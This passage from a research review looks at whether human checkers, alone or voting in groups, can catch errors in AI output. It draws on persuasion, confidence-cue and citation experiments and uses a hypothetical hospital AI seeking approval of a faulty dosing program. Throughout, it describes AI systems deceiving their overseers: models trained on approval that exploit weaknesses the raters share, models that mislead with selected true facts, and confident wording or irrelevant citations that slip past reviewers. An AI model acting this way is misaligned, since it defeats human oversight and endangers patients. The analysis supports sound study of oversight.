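The data needed to tell whether some cases mislead more people than others probably exist. Danry and colleagues used only 28 headlines, so roughly 100 people must have read each deceptive explanation. About 70 people judged each case in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. But both analyses combine the cases. Marusich and colleagues' statistical model of confidence and accuracy accounts for some participants being more accurate than others, but not for some cases being more misleading than others.

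The programming experiment allows a rough estimate. Wen and colleagues report that two people's verdicts on a program had a correlation of 0.63, and that the correlation between people's verdicts and the truth was 0.49. If the truth were the only thing that made students agree, the correlation between two students would be 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. They agreed much more than that. Taking out the part that the truth explains leaves

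(0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.51

as the correlation between their errors. This assumes that the students were about equally accurate and that both figures come from the same programs. With a correlation of 0.51, even an unlimited number of such students would have an effective size of only about two. Kohli's estimates for human annotators, at between four and six, were a good deal higher.

In that case, a majority vote would have helped very little. Before training, each student accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs. Three students voting independently would have accepted 21%, but with this much overlap in their errors the figure would probably be closer to 30%. After training, each student accepted 47.9%, and a majority of three would have accepted 47% or 48% whether or not their errors overlapped, because a vote changes little when each voter's error rate is close to 50%. For the reading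 model in the first row of the table, a vote could have increased the share of wrong answers accepted. If each reader independently has a 65% chance of accepting any wrong answer, a majority of three accepts 72% of them.

We should expect this overlap if a model learns from many people's approval. A trick earns more reward when it works on more raters, so training tends to find weaknesses that people share. The programming reward was built around one such weakness, the habit of testing with simple inputs. A different group of students with the same habit would probably miss the same faults.

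Some kinds of error also seem to be harder for people in general to spot. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), human evaluators rated the logic of several types of fallacious argument. They rated hasty generalisations and false dilemmas more generously than slippery slopes and appeals to the majority. Language models had a different pattern of errors, so a group of humans and models might catch more fallacies. But the results are averages for each type of fallacy, so they don't show whether the same arguments fooled the same people.

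Agreement can also hide differences in how people reached their verdicts. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), who scored language models' answers over three rounds, gave different explanations even when their scores were unanimous. They tended to reward dense answers and missed factual errors that the density concealed. If the hospital's three specialists all approved a report but gave different reasons, their agreement might look like three independent confirmations even though the report's thoroughness had swayed them all.

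Three checkers who all ask the same AI to explain the code may make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI assistance as a new kind of social influence because many people privately consult one authoritative source.

A group can also divide the work and share what it finds, which a lone checker can't do. Five readers could each take a fifth of the text and cover all of it in three minutes, and whoever found the relevant passage could show it to the others. Programmers could pool their tests and reject a program that failed any of them, once someone had confirmed that the test was sound. Pooling would help most if they deliberately tried different and more complicated inputs, since the trained model's programs tended to pass simple tests. None of these experiments let people work this way, so the results may underestimate how well a well-organised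 group would do, though they give little reason to trust a simple vote.

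## Experiments on how persuasive AI is, for true and false claims

The hospital's AI could reply to the pharmacist's objections, which probably makes it harder to resist than the single explanations in those experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved their ratings 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further than its message.

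Most political positions have no ground truth, so a few researchers have used questions with known answers to test whether an AI can move people towards something false.

### AI against debaters and professional fundraisers

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that single messages written by GPT-4 were already about as persuasive as those of political consultants, and more persuasive on some issues. The best evidence on conversations is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human persuader or an AI without being told which, and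 rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 points |
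| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had picked | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI models from four companies | Instructions to use facts and evidence | About 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four were world champions, and the best persuader in the group won £1,000. None of them was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

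The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance.

The gap did close when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7 points, which still left it as persuasive as the best human group in the experiment. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from saying more in the time available.

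In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to an AI. The stake was small, but the result shows that the AI changed what people did with real money as well as what they said in a survey.

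### More claims, and less accurate ones

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned the models different persuasive strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction, and tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Under a given strategy, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

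The later experiments fit this account. Slowing the AI down cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the slower AI also wrote fewer words and gave people longer to think, so these results don't isolate the effect of the claims. *Just the Facts* (2026), in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, comes closer to isolating it. The AI was much less effective when it had to persuade without evidence. It stayed about as effective when it kept its replies short, which halved the number of words and cut the claims by about a third.

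These results may be compatible, because an AI may need facts to be persuasive without needing dozens of them. In the experiments with debaters, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each further claim added less than the last. If that pattern holds, cutting the claims by a third would lower persuasion by about 1.5 points, compared with 4.2 points for the cut from 37 to 12. An experiment could easily miss a 1.5-point difference.

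In the 2025 experiments, accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. A web-searching model that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. They then had two open-source models, one small and one very large, send the reply it ranked highest out of at least 12 candidates. This made them 2.3 points more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Wen and colleagues had found a similar pattern after training on approval.

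It's less clear whether the false claims themselves persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think they are probably a by-product of producing so many claims, because one model became no more persuasive when they told it to make things up. But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Either way, people didn't notice the false claims in the experiments with debaters, where the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

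### A quiz with right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on questions with correct answers. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions on trivia, optical and other illusions, and forecasts of events. Some took it alone. Others chatted during each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers randomly decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. The researchers warned quiz takers that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

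| Who advised the quiz taker | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| A paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped more than people did when it argued for the truth, and did about twice as much damage when it argued against it.

Working alone, people got 29.8% of the questions wrong, and an honest Claude corrected about 41% of those mistakes on balance. A dishonest Claude turned only about 22% of their right answers into wrong ones, but this gap may exist because people already knew some of the answers, rather than because true arguments are more persuasive. Suppose that everyone either knows the answer or guesses between the two options. Then people knew about 40% of the answers and guessed the other 60%, half of them correctly. If the AI could sway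 only the guessers, this rough model implies that it corrected 41% of the wrong guesses when honest and reversed 51% of the right ones when dishonest.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the quiz with another model, DeepSeek v3, and some new questions, quiz takers' accuracy rose by 8.3 points when the model argued for the right answer and fell by 17.5 points when it argued for the wrong one. DeepSeek wasn't significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders overall, but it did persuade more people to choose wrong answers. The comparison is loose because the human persuaders had taken part in the earlier experiment.

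Everyone took the quiz alone. If three people at 70.2% accuracy erred independently, a majority vote would be right 79% of the time. If each of them had first talked to a dishonest Claude, the vote would be right 58% of the time, which is only slightly better than one person who had talked to it.

People learned to distrust the AI. Claude began the quiz about 13 points more persuasive than human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, mostly because of questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Similar experiences with human persuaders made no difference. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and many of the questions were about things people could know for themselves, whereas the hospital's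 checkers would less often know when the AI was wrong.

### Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theories

A fairer test of whether truth helps is to have one model argue both sides of the same kind of question with undecided people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. A model then argued for or against the theory. If it had misled a participant, the researchers told them so afterwards and had an AI correct the false claims.

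In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safety training raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects and argued for the theories just as readily.

The averages don't show that large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favour. Many people came to think the theory might be true after hearing false arguments, and a smaller number gave it up after hearing true ones. The corrections also left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But those people had just learned that the AI had misled them, which the hospital's checkers might never find out.

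In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief about as much when it argued against the theories, by 11.0 points, but it raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them. Its arguments for the theories became less persuasive partly because, in about 15% of conversations, it failed to make the case at all. In many of these, it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

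When the AI did make the case, it kept about two-thirds of its earlier effect. It could do this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so a checker who verified each fact would find nothing wrong. The report on the 400 passed tests similarly omits the simultaneous edits.

The fourth experiment used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points. Whether true claims persuade people more than false ones therefore depends partly on the model's training, since audiences don't reliably favor true claims on their own.

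People were more careful about what they would say in public. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After a compliant model argued for it, that share rose by 4 to 9 points across the three models, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious when a false statement could hurt their reputation. A checker who has to sign an approval might feel the same caution, though writing a post that is never published is only loosely similar to signing a release.

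### The case for discounting these results

These figures may not predict how the hospital's checkers would vote. Moving 13 points towards a housing policy after hearing 37 claims about it may be reasonable, and it isn't a false acceptance, because the policy is neither true nor false. The quiz answers and the conspiracy theories are true or false, but the quiz takers were not allowed to look anything up, and the other participants had chosen theories because they were unsure of them. None of the participants had the job of finding mistakes, and a programmer who expects an error in the code reads a report differently from somebody who is paid £12 an hour to chat.

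Part of this objection can be tested. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. The quiz takers also knew that their adviser might be unhelpful, and they had money at stake. Suspicion alone doesn't seem to protect people much, but neither experiment let them act on it by checking what they were told.

The effects also fade. In 2025, between 36% and 42% of the shift caused by GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation. This is a good reason to doubt that one conversation changes someone's politics permanently, but it is less reassuring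 for a checker, who may vote an hour after reading the report. Fading would help the hospital only if it asked for a second verdict weeks later, before releasing the program.

Persuasiveness also probably isn't a single ability that carries over from one setting to another. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine automated tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models. In most of these tests, another model takes the place of the audience or scores the result. The average correlation between the tests' rankings of the models was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

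The disagreement arises partly because some models refuse manipulative tasks and score zero, which makes unwillingness look like inability. Leaving out refusals reduced the disagreement, but most of it remained. The experiments on people don't depend on these automated scores. But if a developer told the hospital that its model had scored low on one such test, the hospital would learn little about how well that model could defend a faulty dosing program.

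In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade, but GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a model might not argue for a false claim even with that instruction.

### What would have to hold for trained checkers

The effects would carry over only if the checkers' verdicts depended on what the AI tells them. If the programmer opens a child's record on two screens and sees the wrong dose, 37 claims about safety won't change what is on the screen. But the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run any test they liked, and they still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. To mislead the programmer, the AI's arguments would only have to keep them from trying the test that would reveal the error.

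The AI would also have to make more claims than the checkers can verify, or mislead them without saying anything false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that an AI using the most persuasive combination of methods in their experiments made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. A checker who verified five of those claims, chosen at random, would find at least one false claim more than 80% of the time, so anyone with half an hour and a search engine would probably catch an AI that relied on made-up claims. An AI that made only true statements would pass every spot check, and the results for the truth-constrained GPT-4o show that such an AI can still mislead people, though less strongly.

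For an AI to mislead expert checkers, their expertise would have to give only limited protection. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about a policy issue and 7.0 among people who knew less. More educated people's views on conspiracy theories were also slightly harder to change. These are differences among members of the public, and a pharmacist knows far more than they do about children's doses. But she is a layperson on the parts of the program outside her field.

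The AI would also have to keep the checkers' trust. The quiz takers grew more sceptical after they recognised a false argument, but each had to recognise it alone. In a group, a checker who recognised one could make the other two more sceptical as well by telling them before the vote.

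## Experiments on confidence, credentials and citations

A checker can recognise a false argument only if she can follow it. The pharmacist has to judge the parts of the report about code by other signs, such as how certain the AI sounds, how much it has written and what it cites.

### Why a confident tone can be good evidence

Relying on such cues is often reasonable. A cue is evidence for a claim if it accompanies a larger share of true claims than of false ones. Suppose 70 of every 100 claims a colleague makes are true, and she says "I'm certain" when making 80% of her true claims and 20% of her false ones. In 100 claims she says it 62 times, and 56 of those claims are true, so her certainty raises the chance that she is right from 70% to about 90%. Her certainty is informative because being certain and wrong would embarrass her. Similarly, a pharmacist's licence is informative because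 it's hard to get one without knowing about drugs.

A language model can produce these cues without the knowledge they normally signal. If the hospital's AI writes "certain" in every report, the chance that a claim is true is still 70%. A pharmacist who trusts the word as much as she would from a colleague overestimates that chance by 20 percentage points.

### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with instructions to sound authoritative, instructions to sound unsure, or no instruction about tone. Online workers, who could look things up but didn't see these instructions, marked whether each output contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

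| Tone of the output | Outputs in which online workers marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found errors in the authoritative outputs about twice as often as in the unsure ones, but the workers marked errors in the authoritative outputs less than a third as often.

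The figures in the researchers' column are rough. The researchers checked about 300 outputs, some 60 in each style, so the gap between 24.6% and 12.5% amounts to fewer than ten outputs. They also knew what they were testing. Besides changing the tone, the instructions to sound unsure tended to make outputs shorter, so those outputs contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

The workers' figures seem to combine several people's answers. In the first part of the study, Hosking and colleagues had four people mark each output and used the most common answer, and they describe a similar procedure for this part. The workers never spoke to each other, so a lone worker who found an error would usually have been outvoted. That may explain why the figures are so low overall, but not why they fall as the tone becomes more confident.

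The researchers found fewer errors in outputs with long words and technical terms (18.6%) than in outputs written as if for a child (25.0%). The workers marked errors about equally often in both, so they made no use of language complexity as a cue, even though it was mildly informative.

These models are several generations old, and people have had more practice with chatbots since, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

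### Expressed uncertainty

Small differences in how an AI phrases an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people never relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", but did 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of the time after "I am certain it's". The rate was 68% after "I would answer it's", which makes no claim to certainty. The paper's listed figures are all multiples of 4%, so each phrase may have had only about 25 ratings.

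*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges help people find the right answer. Its 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw an answer to each question, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", while for others half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but".

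| What people saw | Ended up right when the AI was right | Ended up wrong when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The improvement from impersonal hedges was too small to be statistically significant.

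The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges helped because people trusted this AI too much, and anything that lowered their trust would have helped. A first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points on questions the AI got right. At those rates, random hedging would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. This estimate is loose because the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

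An AI could also hedge a few harmless points to make its firm claims seem more careful. Kim and colleagues warn that someone could use hedges to make false claims more persuasive, but their results don't show this. People who never saw a hedge accepted the AI's unhedged wrong answers 67% of the time, as did people who had seen impersonal hedges on other questions. The figure was 56% for people who had seen first-person hedges on other questions.

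Whether people saw an AI answer at all mattered more than how it was worded. Among people without the AI, 93% said they based their answer on their own internet search, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers. People without the AI were also more accurate (74.2%) and took less time.

A later experiment used colour instead of words to indicate an AI's supposed confidence. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, which gave a trust score from 1 to 7. Marking passages orange for low confidence and green for high confidence lowered trust by 0.16 points. Trust fell further when people saw only orange. The experiment didn't test whether green markings alone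 would raise trust.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct after reading its explanation. Some questions were multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, and others were trivia. For each question, the researchers also calculated the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to its own answer. In one experiment, they varied how certain the explanation sounded and how long it was, with three levels of each.

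Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Both problems shrank when the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that explanations of low-confidence answers sounded unsure.

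So a model's wording can indicate how reliable an answer is. The hospital would benefit only if something other than the AI's pursuit of approval determined the wording. Training a model on approval works against this, since Hosking and colleagues found that outputs people rated as more assertive also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68).

### Citations that are irrelevant or invented

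In the experiment with Google's answers, some participants saw references with links. These raised trust by only 0.09 points on the seven-point scale, and invalid references (invented ones or broken links) raised it about as much as valid ones. Li and Aral didn't choose the answers for being wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how many false claims people accepted because of a reference.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant web pages or random pages cited for earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, and five citations raised trust no more than one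 did.

Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, possibly because some people checked them. Both kinds appeared as plain numbers, and people could see the web address only by moving the mouse over a number. They did this for just 9.8% of the answers with citations, but 42% of the people who saw citations did it at least once, and those who found an unrelated address may have stopped trusting later citations too. People also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, though they may have checked because they already had doubts.

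Citations can also protect people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased their reliance on right ones. According to the paper, junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't have this benefit. A working link gives people both a reason to believe an answer and a way to check it, so its effect depends on how many people use it to check. In the experiment with medical questions, where people had to find the right answer, they clicked on a link for about a third of the AI's answers. Some only read the titles, and one participant assumed that the AI was right whenever a link's title gave the same answer.

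The hospital's AI might cite a real standard for medical software that doesn't cover simultaneous edits. Li and Aral compared accurate references with invalid ones, and Ding and colleagues compared relevant pages with random ones, so neither experiment tested a real, relevant source that doesn't support the claim. Such a citation would presumably be harder to catch, because a checker who followed the link would find a real document on the right subject.

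### A stated track record, and confident accusations

The accuracy rate a developer publishes for its AI serves as a kind of credential, like a person's licence or degree. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) varied both this credential and the AI's confidence. The 373 participants each judged ten written accounts of experiences such as a car accident or an operation, half of them lies. Each account came with a verdict from an invented AI lie detector, on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true), and participants then gave their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers told some people the detector was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and in each group its verdicts were right about that often.

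People's ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's when the AI labelled an account a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it labelled an account true. The gap widened as the AI became more confident, especially when it labelled an account a lie.

Measuring the gap between a person's answer and the AI's verdict exaggerates how much confidence backfires. Suppose somebody privately rates an account at 60 and always moves halfway towards the AI's verdict. If the verdict is 45, this person answers 52.5, which is 7.5 points away. If the verdict is 5, the person answers 32.5, which is 27.5 points away. The gap is larger in the second case even though the more confident accusation persuaded the person more.

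The accusations had some effect. The AI's verdicts averaged about 25 for accounts it called lies and 75 for accounts it called true, so people must have rated the first group at about 45 and the second at about 69. The difference between people's ratings of the two groups was roughly 20 points even for the AI with a stated accuracy of 54%, barely better than chance, and about 30 points for the more accurate AI.

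The asymmetry holds despite this objection. The absolute size of the gap grew with the AI's confidence when it called an account a lie, but didn't depend on confidence when it called an account true. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. Participants also tended to think they were better at the task than the AI, even when they had read that it was 89% accurate.

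This resistance made their judgments worse. Given a random true account and a random lie, the more accurate AI rated the true one higher about 90% of the time, compared with 76% for people who had seen its verdicts.

An AI trying to get a faulty program approved reassures its checkers, and people in this experiment resisted reassurance much less than accusation. If people respond the same way to claims about software, the hospital's checkers would doubt the AI most when it correctly warned them about a fault. But claims about software don't accuse anyone of lying, so the difference might be smaller.

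### After a confident mistake

A confident mistake should damage an AI's credibility more than a hedged one, provided someone finds it. Suppose the pharmacist thinks the AI is equally likely to be careful or careless. Suppose also that when the AI says "certain", it is right 99% of the time if it is careful and 70% if it is careless. After one exposed error, the odds are 30 to 1 that the AI is careless. If the AI had instead said "probably", and the corresponding figures were 70% and 60%, the same error would leave the odds at only 4 to 3. The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' experiment did become more sceptical of Claude after it had argued against answers they were sure of.

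This penalty works only if checkers discover mistakes. The online workers were least likely to mark errors in the authoritative outputs, so the tone that should bring the largest penalty after an exposed error also makes exposure less likely. The timing of the discovery matters too. The people answering medical questions learned only after the last question that some of the AI's answers might be wrong. By the time the hospital learns of a wrong dose, it may be using a newer model, and its staff may feel that the old model's mistakes no longer matter.

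### Whether expertise protects

The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public, so the evidence about experts is indirect. In the experiment with Google's answers, references raised trust more among people who didn't have a college degree or didn't work in technology, which suggests that graduates and technology workers have some protection against this effect. But those two groups trusted the AI's answers more to begin with. Ding and colleagues found no significant differences in trust between most demographic groups.

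Professional experience doesn't always improve the skill a checker needs. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier reviews which found that people are no better than chance at telling lies from truths, and that experts such as police officers aren't significantly better. Structured methods, such as scoring a statement for particular kinds of detail, can raise accuracy to about 70%. A specialist's advantage probably comes from being able to test what the AI says, rather than from being better at noticing false confidence. For example, a programmer can look up what a software standard covers, but is no better than anyone else at judging a confident sentence about doses.

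### What a cue does to a group

When all the checkers read the same confident report, it pushes most of them in the same direction, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of them share. If 96% of people rely on an answer containing a particular phrase, a majority of three people would rely on it more than 99% of the time, even if they decided independently.

Members of a group with mixed backgrounds may not all fall for the same cue. In the experiment with Google's answers, references had a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, and a larger effect on people without degrees than on people with them. However, the experiment measured individuals and never combined their ratings.

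Mixing specialists can also make a cue more effective. Suppose the fault in the dosing program lies in the programmer's field, and the AI cites a standard that only the programmer knows is irrelevant. Without the citation, the programmer approves the faulty program 20% of the time, and the other two checkers each approve it 40% of the time. The citation raises the other two to 70% but doesn't affect the programmer. If the three vote independently, the chance that a majority approves the program rises from 26% to 57%. If every checker has a veto, the chance of approval rises from 3% to 10%.

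The fault with simultaneous edits might lie outside all three checkers' fields. Each checker may then assume that the citation means something to one of the others. If nobody recognises it as irrelevant, and each checker's chance of approving the faulty program rises from 40% to 70%, the chance that a majority approves it rises from 35% to 78%.

None of these experiments tested specialists on claims inside and outside their own fields, so the percentages in this example are invented. An experimenter could measure the real ones by showing the same false claim, with and without an irrelevant citation, to programmers and pharmacists separately, and then having mixed groups vote on it. The hospital could also ask its checkers to mark which parts of the report they could judge for themselves. If three checkers approved the report but none marked the section on simultaneous edits, the hospital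 would know that nobody had checked that section.

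## Experiments on tailored messages and on whether groups compare notes

An AI that writes to each checker separately could fit its argument to the person reading it, which might make the argument more persuasive. It could also tell checkers different things, which works only if they don't compare what they heard. Many experiments have tested whether tailoring makes arguments more persuasive. Evidence on whether checkers would compare notes comes mostly from research on how groups share information, in which nobody was trying to mislead the group.

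### Arguments fitted to a person

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4 by text for about 10 minutes. Half the opponents of each kind received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that people came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

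The original paper concluded that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. But *Author Correction* (2026), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, fixed a calculation error in the comparison between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it. The corrected estimate is that the information raised the odds of persuasion by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%. The experiment is therefore compatible both with tailoring having no effect and with it more than doubling those odds.

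A much larger experiment, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found no gain from tailoring. It studied 8,587 Americans, most of whom read one message of about 200 words by GPT-4 on one of four policy issues. Some read a message fitted to between one and nine of their own attributes, such as age, occupation and party. Others read a generic message, or one fitted to attributes they didn't have. The table shows how far each kind of message moved people's support, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing.

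| Issue | Fitted to the reader | Generic | Fitted to somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the generic message did slightly better than the tailored one, though the difference could be chance. The 95% interval for the effect of tailoring, calculated from the reported P value, runs from about −3.6 to +0.9 points, so a large benefit is unlikely for this kind of message. Using more attributes made no detectable difference. Tailoring added less than one point in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

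### Why other studies found gains

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) did find that tailoring works, but most of their studies made a different comparison. In the first, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for outgoing people and another for quiet people. Participants said which they found more effective, then took a personality test. The more extraverted they were, the more they favoured the advertisement for outgoing people. Openness to new experiences had a similar effect, but agreeableness didn't. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar result for real political advertisements from Facebook, which people rated as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness.

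These results show that a message suited to the reader persuades better than one suited to somebody unlike the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts found the same on NATO, where the correctly fitted message moved people by 5.6 points and the wrongly fitted one by 1.0. But an AI can always send a generic message instead, and on NATO the generic message did best. A bad fit can clearly make a message less persuasive, but it is much less certain that a good fit adds anything to a strong general argument.

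Matz and colleagues conclude from four studies that personalised messages have more influence, but only the last study compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. Those advertisements were for a weekend in Rome and a pair of sneakers.

They also relied mostly on people's ratings of the messages. In a preregistered study, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advertisement and one political speech. They rated matching messages as more effective, but the study found no detectable increase in how much they were willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician. Similarly, a pharmacist might find a report well suited to her and still refuse to sign the release.

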